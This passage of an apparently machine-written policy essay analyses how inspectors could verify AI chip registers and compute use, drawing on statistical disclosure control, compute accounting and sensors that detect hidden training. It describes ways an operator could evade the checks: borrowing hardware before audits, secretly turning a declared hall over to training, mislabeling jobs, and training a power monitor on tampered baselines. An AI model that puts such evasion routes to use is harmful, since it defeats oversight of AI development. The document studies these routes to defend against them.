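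Visiting the slots is more effective. A chip can't be in two places at once, so the second slot will be empty or contain something else. The operator could also prove cryptographically that all the serial numbers in its tree are different, without revealing them.

Two operators might list the same chips, and neither operator's proof would reveal the overlap. Bitcoin exchanges face the same problem when two of them claim the same money. *A ZK-SNARK based Proof of Assets Protocol for Bitcoin Exchanges* (2022) describes an optional part of the Provisions protocol in which exchanges show that their assets don't overlap. Chip owners would need a similar check across all their accounts, which would have to refer to the same moment.

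With nested accounts, inspectors still need to count all the halls at once, or the operator could borrow hardware from one to fill another. An exchange can cheat an audit in a similar way, by borrowing money shortly beforehand and returning it afterward. Mohamed and Karame recommend more frequent proofs, but for chips even hourly proofs wouldn't help if inspectors visited the halls on different days.

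## What would nested accounts still give away?

Readers can often calculate a sealed figure from the open ones around it. Statistical agencies have dealt with this problem for decades, because they publish industry totals while promising to keep each firm's answers secret.

### Subtraction and dominance

The figures in nested accounts have to add up, so opening one can reveal another. Suppose an AI developer rents the whole of the example operator's second campus and wants to keep its size confidential. After an alarm at the first campus, the operator opens that campus's total, 72,000 chips. The inspectorate already knows the regional total, so it can work out that the second campus has 144,000 − 72,000 = 72,000 chips, even though that figure is still sealed.

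Combining several firms in one total doesn't always hide how many chips each has. Suppose a small second firm has 6,000 chips in the same area, and the inspectorate publishes a total of 150,000 for both firms. The second firm can subtract its own chips and learn that the example operator has exactly 144,000. Anyone else who knows that the second firm is small can use 150,000 as an estimate of the operator's total, which is only 4% too high.

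Agencies test for this before they publish a total, most simply by requiring a minimum number of contributors. *Magnitude tabular data*, sdcTools' European handbook chapter, normally sets the minimum at three, because each of two contributors could work out the other's figure. It also warns agencies to combine a company's branches before counting. The area in the example has three sites but only two firms, so it would fall short of that minimum.

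Under the dominance rule, a total is unsafe if its largest contributors account for more than a certain percentage of it. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) gives 75% as one possible threshold for a single contributor, and the example operator accounts for 96% of the total.

The p-percent rule protects the largest firm from the second largest, which is in the best position to estimate its figure. If T is the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the second largest, a total is safe if

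T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the combined chip count of all firms except the two largest. It is also the error the second-largest firm makes if it subtracts its own chips from the total and assumes the rest belong to the largest firm. The British manual says p is typically between 5 and 25. With only two firms, the left side is zero, so the total fails for any p.

If three more firms with 6,000 chips each moved into the area, the total would be 168,000. A small firm would then estimate the example operator's holdings at 162,000, which is 12.5% too high. That passes the rule for p = 10, but the operator would still have 86% of the total, which fails the 75% dominance test. The total would pass both tests only if the other firms had 48,000 chips between them. Few areas are likely to have that many chips outside the largest firm, so an inspectorate that followed these rules might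 be able to publish only national totals.

Even totals could reveal something to a reader who already knows most of the parts. The European handbook gives the example of a financial adviser who works for three of the four firms in a total. Similarly, if a national total included every make of chip, NVIDIA could subtract its own sales, which it knows roughly, to estimate how many of the chips were Google's and Amazon's own designs.

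A firm that agrees to publish its own total can also reveal another firm's. If the example operator let the inspectorate publish its count of 144,000 chips, perhaps to impress investors, anyone could subtract that from the combined 150,000 to get the second firm's total.

### What a series of totals shows

Successive totals show how fast a firm is installing hardware, as described earlier, and even national totals can point to a single large site. Ireland's Central Statistics Office publishes only national figures for data centers' electricity use. A small number of sites account for most of that use, according to its *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025*.

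Quarterly CSO figures since 2015 show when the growth happened. The largest increase came in early 2022, when consumption rose from 1,069 gigawatt hours in one quarter to 1,194 in the next. Average demand rose by about 69 MW, equivalent to roughly half of one of the example operator's campuses. If only one large site had opened that winter, a competitor could have attributed most of the increase to it.

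The example operator's regional total would be easier to interpret, because it covers a single firm. If it rose from 126,000 to 144,000 in one quarter, readers could conclude that the operator had filled a new hall, even if every hall total were sealed.

### What serial numbers reveal

Each chip record that the operator opens contains a serial number, and a few serial numbers can be enough to estimate how many chips the manufacturer has made. British and American intelligence used this method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from captured tanks.

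Suppose the numbers start at 1 and have no gaps. If someone sees k of them at random and the highest is m, the best estimate of the total, N, is

N = m × (1 + 1/k) − 1

With 20 numbers and a highest of 190,000, this gives 190,000 × 1.05 − 1 = 199,499, or about 199,500.

The last number in the series is probably a little higher than the highest one seen, and the average gap between the seen numbers suggests how much higher. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) explains that k observations create k gaps, counting the one below the lowest number. Here the 20 gaps contain 189,980 unseen numbers, an average of 9,499 each. Adding that average to 190,000, the highest number seen, gives an estimate of 199,499. The typical error is about 5% with 20 numbers and less than 1% with 149, the sample size in the earlier example.

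Starting the series at a secret number gives little protection. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive a second formula that uses s, the difference between the highest and lowest numbers seen:

N = s × (1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1

If 20 numbers ranged from 509,000 to 690,000, the estimate would be about 200,000.

The wartime statistical estimates were much more accurate than those of conventional intelligence. For August 1942, Clark and colleagues report a statistical estimate of 327 tanks and an intelligence estimate of 1,550, while German records showed 342. The statistical method was less accurate for June 1940, when it gave 169 tanks and the true figure was 122, but the intelligence estimate was 1,000.

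Estimating a manufacturer's output from serial numbers depends on how it assigns them. Tank gearboxes typically had continuous sequences, but chassis numbers came in blocks separated by gaps, according to *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023). One operator's chips are not a random sample of a manufacturer's output, because they arrive in a few large deliveries. Their highest number would mainly show how far production had got by the last delivery. Records from many operators would give a better estimate. Such an estimate could be a serious disclosure for Google, which doesn't publish how many of its own chips it has.

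Manufacturers can prevent it by using random identifiers. MacRumors' *Apple Planning Switch to Randomized Serial Numbers for Future Products* (2021) describes Apple's plan to replace serial numbers that contain manufacturing information with random strings of 8 to 14 characters. Random numbers also make forgery harder. EU rules on medicines (EUR-Lex) call for randomized serial numbers so that counterfeiters have almost no chance of guessing a valid one.

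Random identifiers would weaken detection only slightly if the inspectorate can check them against a list from the factory. Without a list, it would lose some useful clues, because a missing block in a numbered series can point to a missing delivery and random numbers have no visible gaps. Existing chips would not benefit, because they keep the identifiers that the factory burned into them.

### What repeated checks add up to

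An operator opens very few records in a single random check, but the inspectorate can keep the results. The table assumes that the example operator opens 149 randomly chosen chip records every quarter and that its hardware stays where it is.

| Time | Chip records opened | Racks with at least one opened record | Typical error in estimating a hall's 18,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 149 | 144 (7%) | 3,900 |
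| One year | 596 | 516 (26%) | 1,950 |
| Three years | 1,788 | 1,182 (59%) | 1,130 |
| Five years | 2,980 | 1,549 (77%) | 870 |

After five years, the inspectorate would have opened records for only about 2% of the chips. But all 72 chips in a rack are normally the same model, so a record for one chip would show the model of the whole rack, and the inspectorate would have at least one record for more than three-quarters of the racks.

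The files would also reveal the sealed hall totals. Each opened record names a hall, and a hall with an eighth of the chips will appear in about an eighth of the records. Someone who stole five years of results could estimate each hall's total to within about 5% without opening any of the hall seals. In practice the estimate would be somewhat worse, because operators replace and move hardware.

Inspectors could avoid this second leak by choosing the same number of chips from every hall. But they would then check a smaller share of the chips in large halls, so a loss there would be harder to find. They could also delete the records after each check, though deletion has the drawbacks mentioned earlier.

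### What statistical agencies do to unsafe figures

When a figure fails one of the tests, an agency usually leaves it out, which statisticians call suppression. It often has to leave out a second figure too, because readers could otherwise find the first by subtraction. In the European handbook's example, an industry's total production is 56,600 and two of its three branches produced 47,600 and 8,002, so the third must have produced 998.

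Choosing the second figure to hide takes care. Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* includes a table of mining companies in which every figure for one region is hidden, but readers can recover them all by subtracting the other region's figures from the national totals. According to the British manual, protecting one figure can require hiding up to three others. If the example operator had two campuses and two chip models, and published the number of chips of each model at each campus, hiding one of the four figures would mean hiding all four.

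Readers can also work out limits on the hidden figures. If two halls with hidden chip counts hold 30,000 chips between them and neither has room for more than 18,000, each must hold at least 12,000.

Agencies can also publish a less exact figure, or publish it later. In controlled rounding, they round each figure up or down to a neighboring multiple of some base, choosing the direction so that the rounded parts add up to the rounded total. Suppose the example operator's eight halls each had 17,400 chips, or 139,200 in all. Ordinary rounding to the nearest thousand would give 17,000 for each hall and 139,000 for the total, but the eight halls would add up to only 136,000. Controlled rounding would round three of the halls up to 18,000, so that the eight added up to 139,000.

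A range, such as those in chemical declarations, is less precise still. Delay works because competitors value recent figures most.

Another method is to add noise, which means changing the figures by random amounts. The US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Methods for Tabular Data* describes multiplying each site's figure by a number close to either 1.1 or 0.9. The figures for a company's sites all change in the same direction, so that the changes don't cancel out and reveal its total.

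The next table shows what each remedy would hide if the public had to rely on the published figures.

| Remedy | Published for a hall of 18,000 chips | What readers could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a second hall | 36,000 for two halls together | Any move between the two halls |
| Controlled rounding to thousands | 18,000 | A loss of up to 999 chips |
| Range | 15,000–20,000 | A loss of up to 3,000 chips |
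| One-year delay | 18,000, a year later | Any loss during that year |
| Noise of about 10% | About 16,200 or 19,800 | A loss of about 1,800 chips, which would look like noise |

All five are suitable for publication if the inspectorate has already checked the exact figures, but outsiders such as researchers would be less able to notice anything the inspectorate had missed. With a one-year delay, for example, a violator could finish four 90-day training runs before the public saw the first figure.

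Agencies keep the settings of their rules secret, but secrecy would be harder under a treaty. In the American committee's example, readers know that an agency protects hidden figures by exactly 20% in each direction. If they calculate that a figure must lie between 80 and 120, they know that it is 100. States would probably insist on negotiating these percentages, so they would all know them. An agreement could instead specify only the type of rule and let the inspectorate choose the numbers.

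### What an operator could withhold from the inspectorate

Statistical agencies receive exact answers and blur only what they publish. If the example operator blurred its figures before the inspectorate saw them, the inspectorate's checks would be less reliable.

Hiding a second hall would sometimes be acceptable because, as shown earlier, checking two halls as a pair can still detect the loss of 1,290 chips if the two halls' errors are independent.

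Rounding a hall's total to the nearest hundred would raise its detection limit of about 660 chips by only about 1%, but it would hide little except the exact quantity in a customer's contract. Rounding to the nearest thousand would hide more but raise the detection limit to about 1,150 chips.

Replacing the totals with ranges as wide as the one in the table would hide too much. Such ranges are more useful for the discrepancy, because the proof described earlier shows only that the discrepancy is below the alarm level.

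The operator could delay disclosing details that inspectors don't need for a count, such as a customer's name or the network layout. It would seal them immediately and open them a year later if a dispute arose. Delaying the totals would be much riskier. The seal would preserve the evidence, but inspectors would discover missing chips only after someone had finished using them.

Adding noise to the declared figures is unsuitable because a 10% change to a hall's total is 1,800 chips, nearly three times the detection limit. Noise would also disrupt the sums that nested accounts depend on. If the operator multiplied one campus's 72,000 chips by 1.12 and the other's by 1.09, the declared figures would add up to 159,120 instead of 144,000. The operator could change the regional total to 159,120, but it would then no longer match suppliers' delivery records.

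The American committee describes a more careful method, controlled tabular adjustment, which replaces sensitive figures with safe ones and adjusts other figures so the table still adds up. The operator might report 79,200 chips on one campus and 64,800 on the other. The total would be correct, but an inspectorate couldn't distinguish the adjustment from 7,200 chips that had really moved.

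## Can a count of chips show that capacity has been put to another use?

A register can list every chip correctly and still miss a violation, because it doesn't show what the chips are doing. As the earlier table of events showed, a change of use leaves the totals the same at every level of detail, so counting more often or in more detail wouldn't reveal it.

This gap matters only if an agreement restricts how operators use their chips. If it only capped the number of chips, operators could switch them between tasks freely. But most of the proposed agreements would restrict training, and the same chips can train models or run them for customers.

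### A hall that changes jobs

Suppose the example operator declares that one of its halls serves customers, meaning the 18,000 chips there run finished models to answer users' questions. At the start of a quarter, the operator sends those questions to other halls and uses the declared hall to train a forbidden model for 90 days.

| Hardware check | Result before the switch | Result during the training run |
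|---|---|---|
| Chip records for the hall | All 18,000 chips in their slots | All 18,000 chips in their slots |
| Racks in the hall | 250, with 72 chips each | 250, with 72 chips each |
| Hall total | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Campus total | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| Region total | 144,000 | 144,000 |

At 40% utilization, the hall would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 64 days and reach 1.4 × 10²⁶ by the end. Inspectors could visit every week and open any number of sealed records without finding a discrepancy.

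The quickest way for a cloud operator to reallocate chips is to give them new work without moving them. The operator only has to instruct its scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, whereas moving 250 racks would probably take weeks. Cloud companies reassign chips constantly as customers come and go.

An operator that diverts a hall to training still needs spare capacity elsewhere for its customers, and a hall built only to serve customers might lack the fast network that a large training run needs. Inspectors who knew the network layout could tell which halls were capable of a large run, but not which ones were carrying one out.

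The operator might not know about the switch, because a tenant that leases the whole hall decides what to run there. Baker and colleagues suggest making cloud providers responsible for reporting violations by their customers. If a provider could reasonably have noticed a violation but didn't report it, the inspectorate could treat that as a sign of complicity.

### Accounting for the hours

To detect a change of use, an inspectorate has to count chip-hours by type of work. One chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, so the hall's 18,000 chips provide about 38.9 million chip-hours over the 90 days (18,000 × 24 × 90). The operator would have to account for all of them.

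Suppose that in a normal quarter, an operator uses 30 million chip-hours to answer customers' questions, and the other 8.9 million go to repairs or idle time. If it trained a model instead, it could either leave the hours unexplained or falsely report 30 million chip-hours of answering questions and 8.9 million of idle time. Inspectors could check the claimed work by rerunning some of it, and the claimed idle time by measuring electricity use, since idle chips draw much less power than busy ones.

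This is the approach that Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. They chose to account for computing power because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up too little physical space to track. Their scheme requires four things to be true:

- The chips really did the work that the operator declared.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
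- Nobody has a large undeclared cluster.

The hardware register helps with the last of these and supplies the number of available hours for the third. If any of the four checks is weak, a violator will exploit it. A violator could also combine a small amount of unexplained time in a declared hall with a small hidden site. Baker and colleagues propose a safety margin for this, such as setting each check's threshold at half the size of the violation the agreement is meant to prevent.

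The accounts are only as accurate as the estimate of how long each job should take. Chips rarely run at full speed, so an operator could overstate the time its declared jobs needed. If inspectors can judge the hall's efficiency only to within 10%, about 3.9 million chip-hours could go to other work. At 40% utilization, that is enough for 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to work out the best achievable efficiency and the expected power draw for a given job and cluster.

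Inspectors could check that the work was genuine by rerunning parts of it on a small cluster that both sides have secured. The cluster would take in the operator's code and data but release only a short result, such as "compliant". Some AI chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which aims to let two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing each other the data. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could hack current versions of the feature.

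### What an AI company would log and publish

In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposed that AI companies regularly report how they use their computing power and have outside auditors check the reports (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). The aim is "pacing", or delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability.

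A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how it might work. Each company would keep a database of all the chip-hours it uses, with an entry for every job. Every entry would give the chip type and the time, and the other details would depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who ran it | What else the company would log |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code, datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that it started |
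| Answering customers | The customer's account or access key | Model, amount of text, transcripts, and whether the output goes into training |
| Running models for the company's own staff | The access key | The same, plus any AI research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, amount of text, transcripts, and the work it was monitoring |

The company would have no transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid it to keep their data. It would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and then use AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs counted as "capabilities" work. This would include training more capable models, experiments to improve algorithms or data, and work that improved both safety and capabilities.

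According to Lifland, the auditor would have to check that the computing it can see matches the company's claims, and that the company isn't using other computing out of sight. For the first check, the auditor would presumably need access to at least some of the log. The second check requires a reliable hardware inventory, so a count of chips is still necessary, though not enough.

The public would see much less. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks giving the share of computing power that went to each class of work, the conversion rates between chips, the methods used, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be selected. Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential.

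The next table shows their example company before and after it moves computing power away from capabilities research. The percentages add up if customer work that feeds into training has its own row. The 1% in that row is what remains of their 20% total for capabilities.

| Class of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the output then going into training | 2% | 1% |
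| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If this company used all of the example operator's 144,000 chips, it would take about 65,000 of them off capabilities research without removing them from their racks. Its hardware declaration would be the same before and after, so the company could not use it to prove that it had slowed down.

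### How much a 6% error could hide

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic version is reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even with that incentive. They base this estimate on reasoning about the attacks they foresee and possible countermeasures, not on an actual audit.

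An error of 6% of total computing power would matter little for their own purpose. A company that claimed to use 20% for capabilities might really be using 26%, which is still far below the 66% it started with.

An agreement that banned particular training runs would need much better accuracy. For the example operator's region, 6% is equivalent to 8,640 chips working full time. Those chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations in two weeks and complete a run of 10²⁶ in about 134 days. Using the same operator's hall totals, an inspectorate could reliably detect the removal of 660 chips. On these assumptions, it could detect missing hardware much more precisely than misused hours.

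### The choice of detail returns

Records of use have their own levels of detail, and the finest are more sensitive than any list of chips.

| What the inspectorate receives | What it reveals | What could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each class of work | How much effort goes into research | Research under another label |
| Hours for each project | Research priorities and timing | Forbidden work inside a permitted project |
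| A record of each job | Customers, models and the size of training runs | Jobs with false descriptions |
| Code, data and transcripts | Trade secrets and users' conversations | Little, if the records are complete and genuine |

Baker and colleagues also consider declarations of ownership less directly useful to a competitor than declarations about use, which would contain the models and algorithms that make an AI company valuable. They acknowledge that a state could use a list of data centers to choose military targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

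Broad classes protect these secrets, but they rely on how companies label their work. Suppose a company's staff use an AI agent to fix the billing system in the morning and to improve the code for training the next model in the afternoon. Both jobs could be "internal use" in a coarse report, although only the second advances AI. Even an honest company would have to make many such judgments, and it would have an incentive to decide doubtful cases in its own favor.

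Dean and Larsen accept that they can't define capabilities work precisely, but say the exact boundary isn't very important as long as a company can't use the computing power on the permitted side to make large advances. That is reasonable for a few borderline experiments, but someone still has to look inside the permitted projects to find out whether a large advance is happening.

The random sample of 30 projects would help detect mislabeling. If a tenth of the computing power labeled non-capabilities really went to capabilities research, a sample weighted by size would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If only 2% was mislabeled, the chance would be about 45%. These figures assume that a reader could recognize a mislabeled project from its description, which the company would write.

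Inspectors could also start by auditing the jobs that use the most computing power to see whether they are capabilities research, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests. Thousands of small jobs could then stay private, but a violator would have a reason to break a large job into small ones. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect this. An inspectorate with only class totals can't see the patterns across a customer's jobs that a provider can, so it would have to rely on the provider or ask for more detail.

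Cankaya expects that checking only broad figures, such as the split between training and running models, wouldn't be enough for an agreement in which a state had much to gain from secret cheating. The plan in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) to seal a cluster's data traffic is one response. It aims to show that the cluster ran no undeclared work, using evidence that the operator can't alter.

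### Watching the current

A physical measurement could sometimes replace part of the record. If a sensor can show that no training is happening in a hall that serves customers, the operator may not have to disclose the customers' transcripts to prove it.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this idea on a GPU, the most common type of AI chip. Kimpson used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a wire without cutting it, to measure the current flowing to the chip during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model). A statistical model then learned what the current looked like during the permitted work, idling and inference, so that it could flag anything different. It needed no examples of training.

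The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In another test, the chip alternated between declared inference and hidden training. The monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate would be a problem in a large building. If each of the 18,000 chips in the example operator's hall had a monitor that gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the hall would have about 49,000 false alarms a day. The rate is also very uncertain, since it is estimated from a single alarm. But a forbidden run would keep thousands of chips in alarm together for weeks, so inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms. Kimpson's test doesn't show how well that would work across a whole hall.

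Fitting fewer sensors would reduce the number of alarms. A random sample of 40 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one used in a run on 1,290 chips. However, an operator that knew which 40 chips had sensors could avoid using them, so inspectors would have to hide the sensors, move them around or monitor every chip.

The method also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. An incomplete recording is easy to notice. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. It is more dangerous if the operator trains a model during the recording, because the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and may then miss hidden training without raising any alarms on declared work. Inspectors might prevent this by supplying the programs and supervising the recording, but the programs would have to resemble the operator's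 real work.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Tajdari (2026) tried to recognize training from a chip's routine status readings, which reflect the physical effects of a computation without exposing the model or its data. The study tested the detection method in five rounds, each with new attempts to defeat it. These readings don't need extra sensors, but the inspectorate has to trust the chip and the software that report them.

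Neither kind of measurement would settle the disputes over labels. Safety research can also involve training, and the current it draws might look much the same as that of capabilities research. Conversely, some of the work behind a new model is physically inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a task, which developers then use to improve it. A hall of chips doing this could pass for one that serves customers, and only a record of where the output went would show the difference.

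Cryptographic proofs could help identify the model that produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a provider commits to one model and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. To rule out a hidden run, the proofs would have to cover nearly all of the example hall's chip-hours, because a proof about one answer doesn't show what the other chips were doing.

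### Is it worth the trouble?

Logging every job, classifying it and paying an auditor would be a considerable burden, particularly if reports came out every two weeks. Larsen and Dean (2026), introducing *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on their group's blog, reply that if companies build and test the process now, later regulation would be quicker to write and easier to follow. They also expect that executives who had to sign the reports would investigate their own companies more carefully to avoid making a false statement, so they want the disclosures to carry legal liability, at first through the safety frameworks that California requires and later through financial reports. They concede that liability wouldn't stop executives who were willing to lie, or employees who hid work from them.

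They published quickly because they consider the problem urgent, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail. Lifland has "medium" confidence in the argument for disclosures.

A narrower rule might need fewer judgments about labels. The Institute for Progress would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and encourage companies to move resources elsewhere only if they passed a threshold. Another option is to make companies wait some months before using a new model for their own AI research. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers a block on such use to limits on computing power. Lifland and Dean reply in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) that caps are about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and they would ideally combine the two. Lifland also argues that a waiting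 period needs the same accounts, since inspectors would have to know that none of the company's chips were running the restricted model.

Opinions differ on which checks to develop first. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, reports growing interest in proving that chips are only running permitted models, which would support a complete pause on training. Checking that training stays within limits is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue, and Lui warns against putting nearly all effort into the first approach. For the example operator, the first approach would suit a hall that only ever serves customers, but it wouldn't be enough for one where a developer may train only small models.

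Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around both the security features in chips and the external sensors until research has advanced substantially. They see more immediate promise in interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers, which need relatively little preparation. But there may be no whistleblowers if everyone involved stays loyal, and interviews may reveal nothing if staff can lie without being caught.

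A treaty to stop training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose author doesn't claim to be an expert. On that view, better tools for checking workloads would let the data centers turn back on. Until then, the example operator's customers could lose the use of a hall because nobody could confirm that it was being used only to answer their questions.
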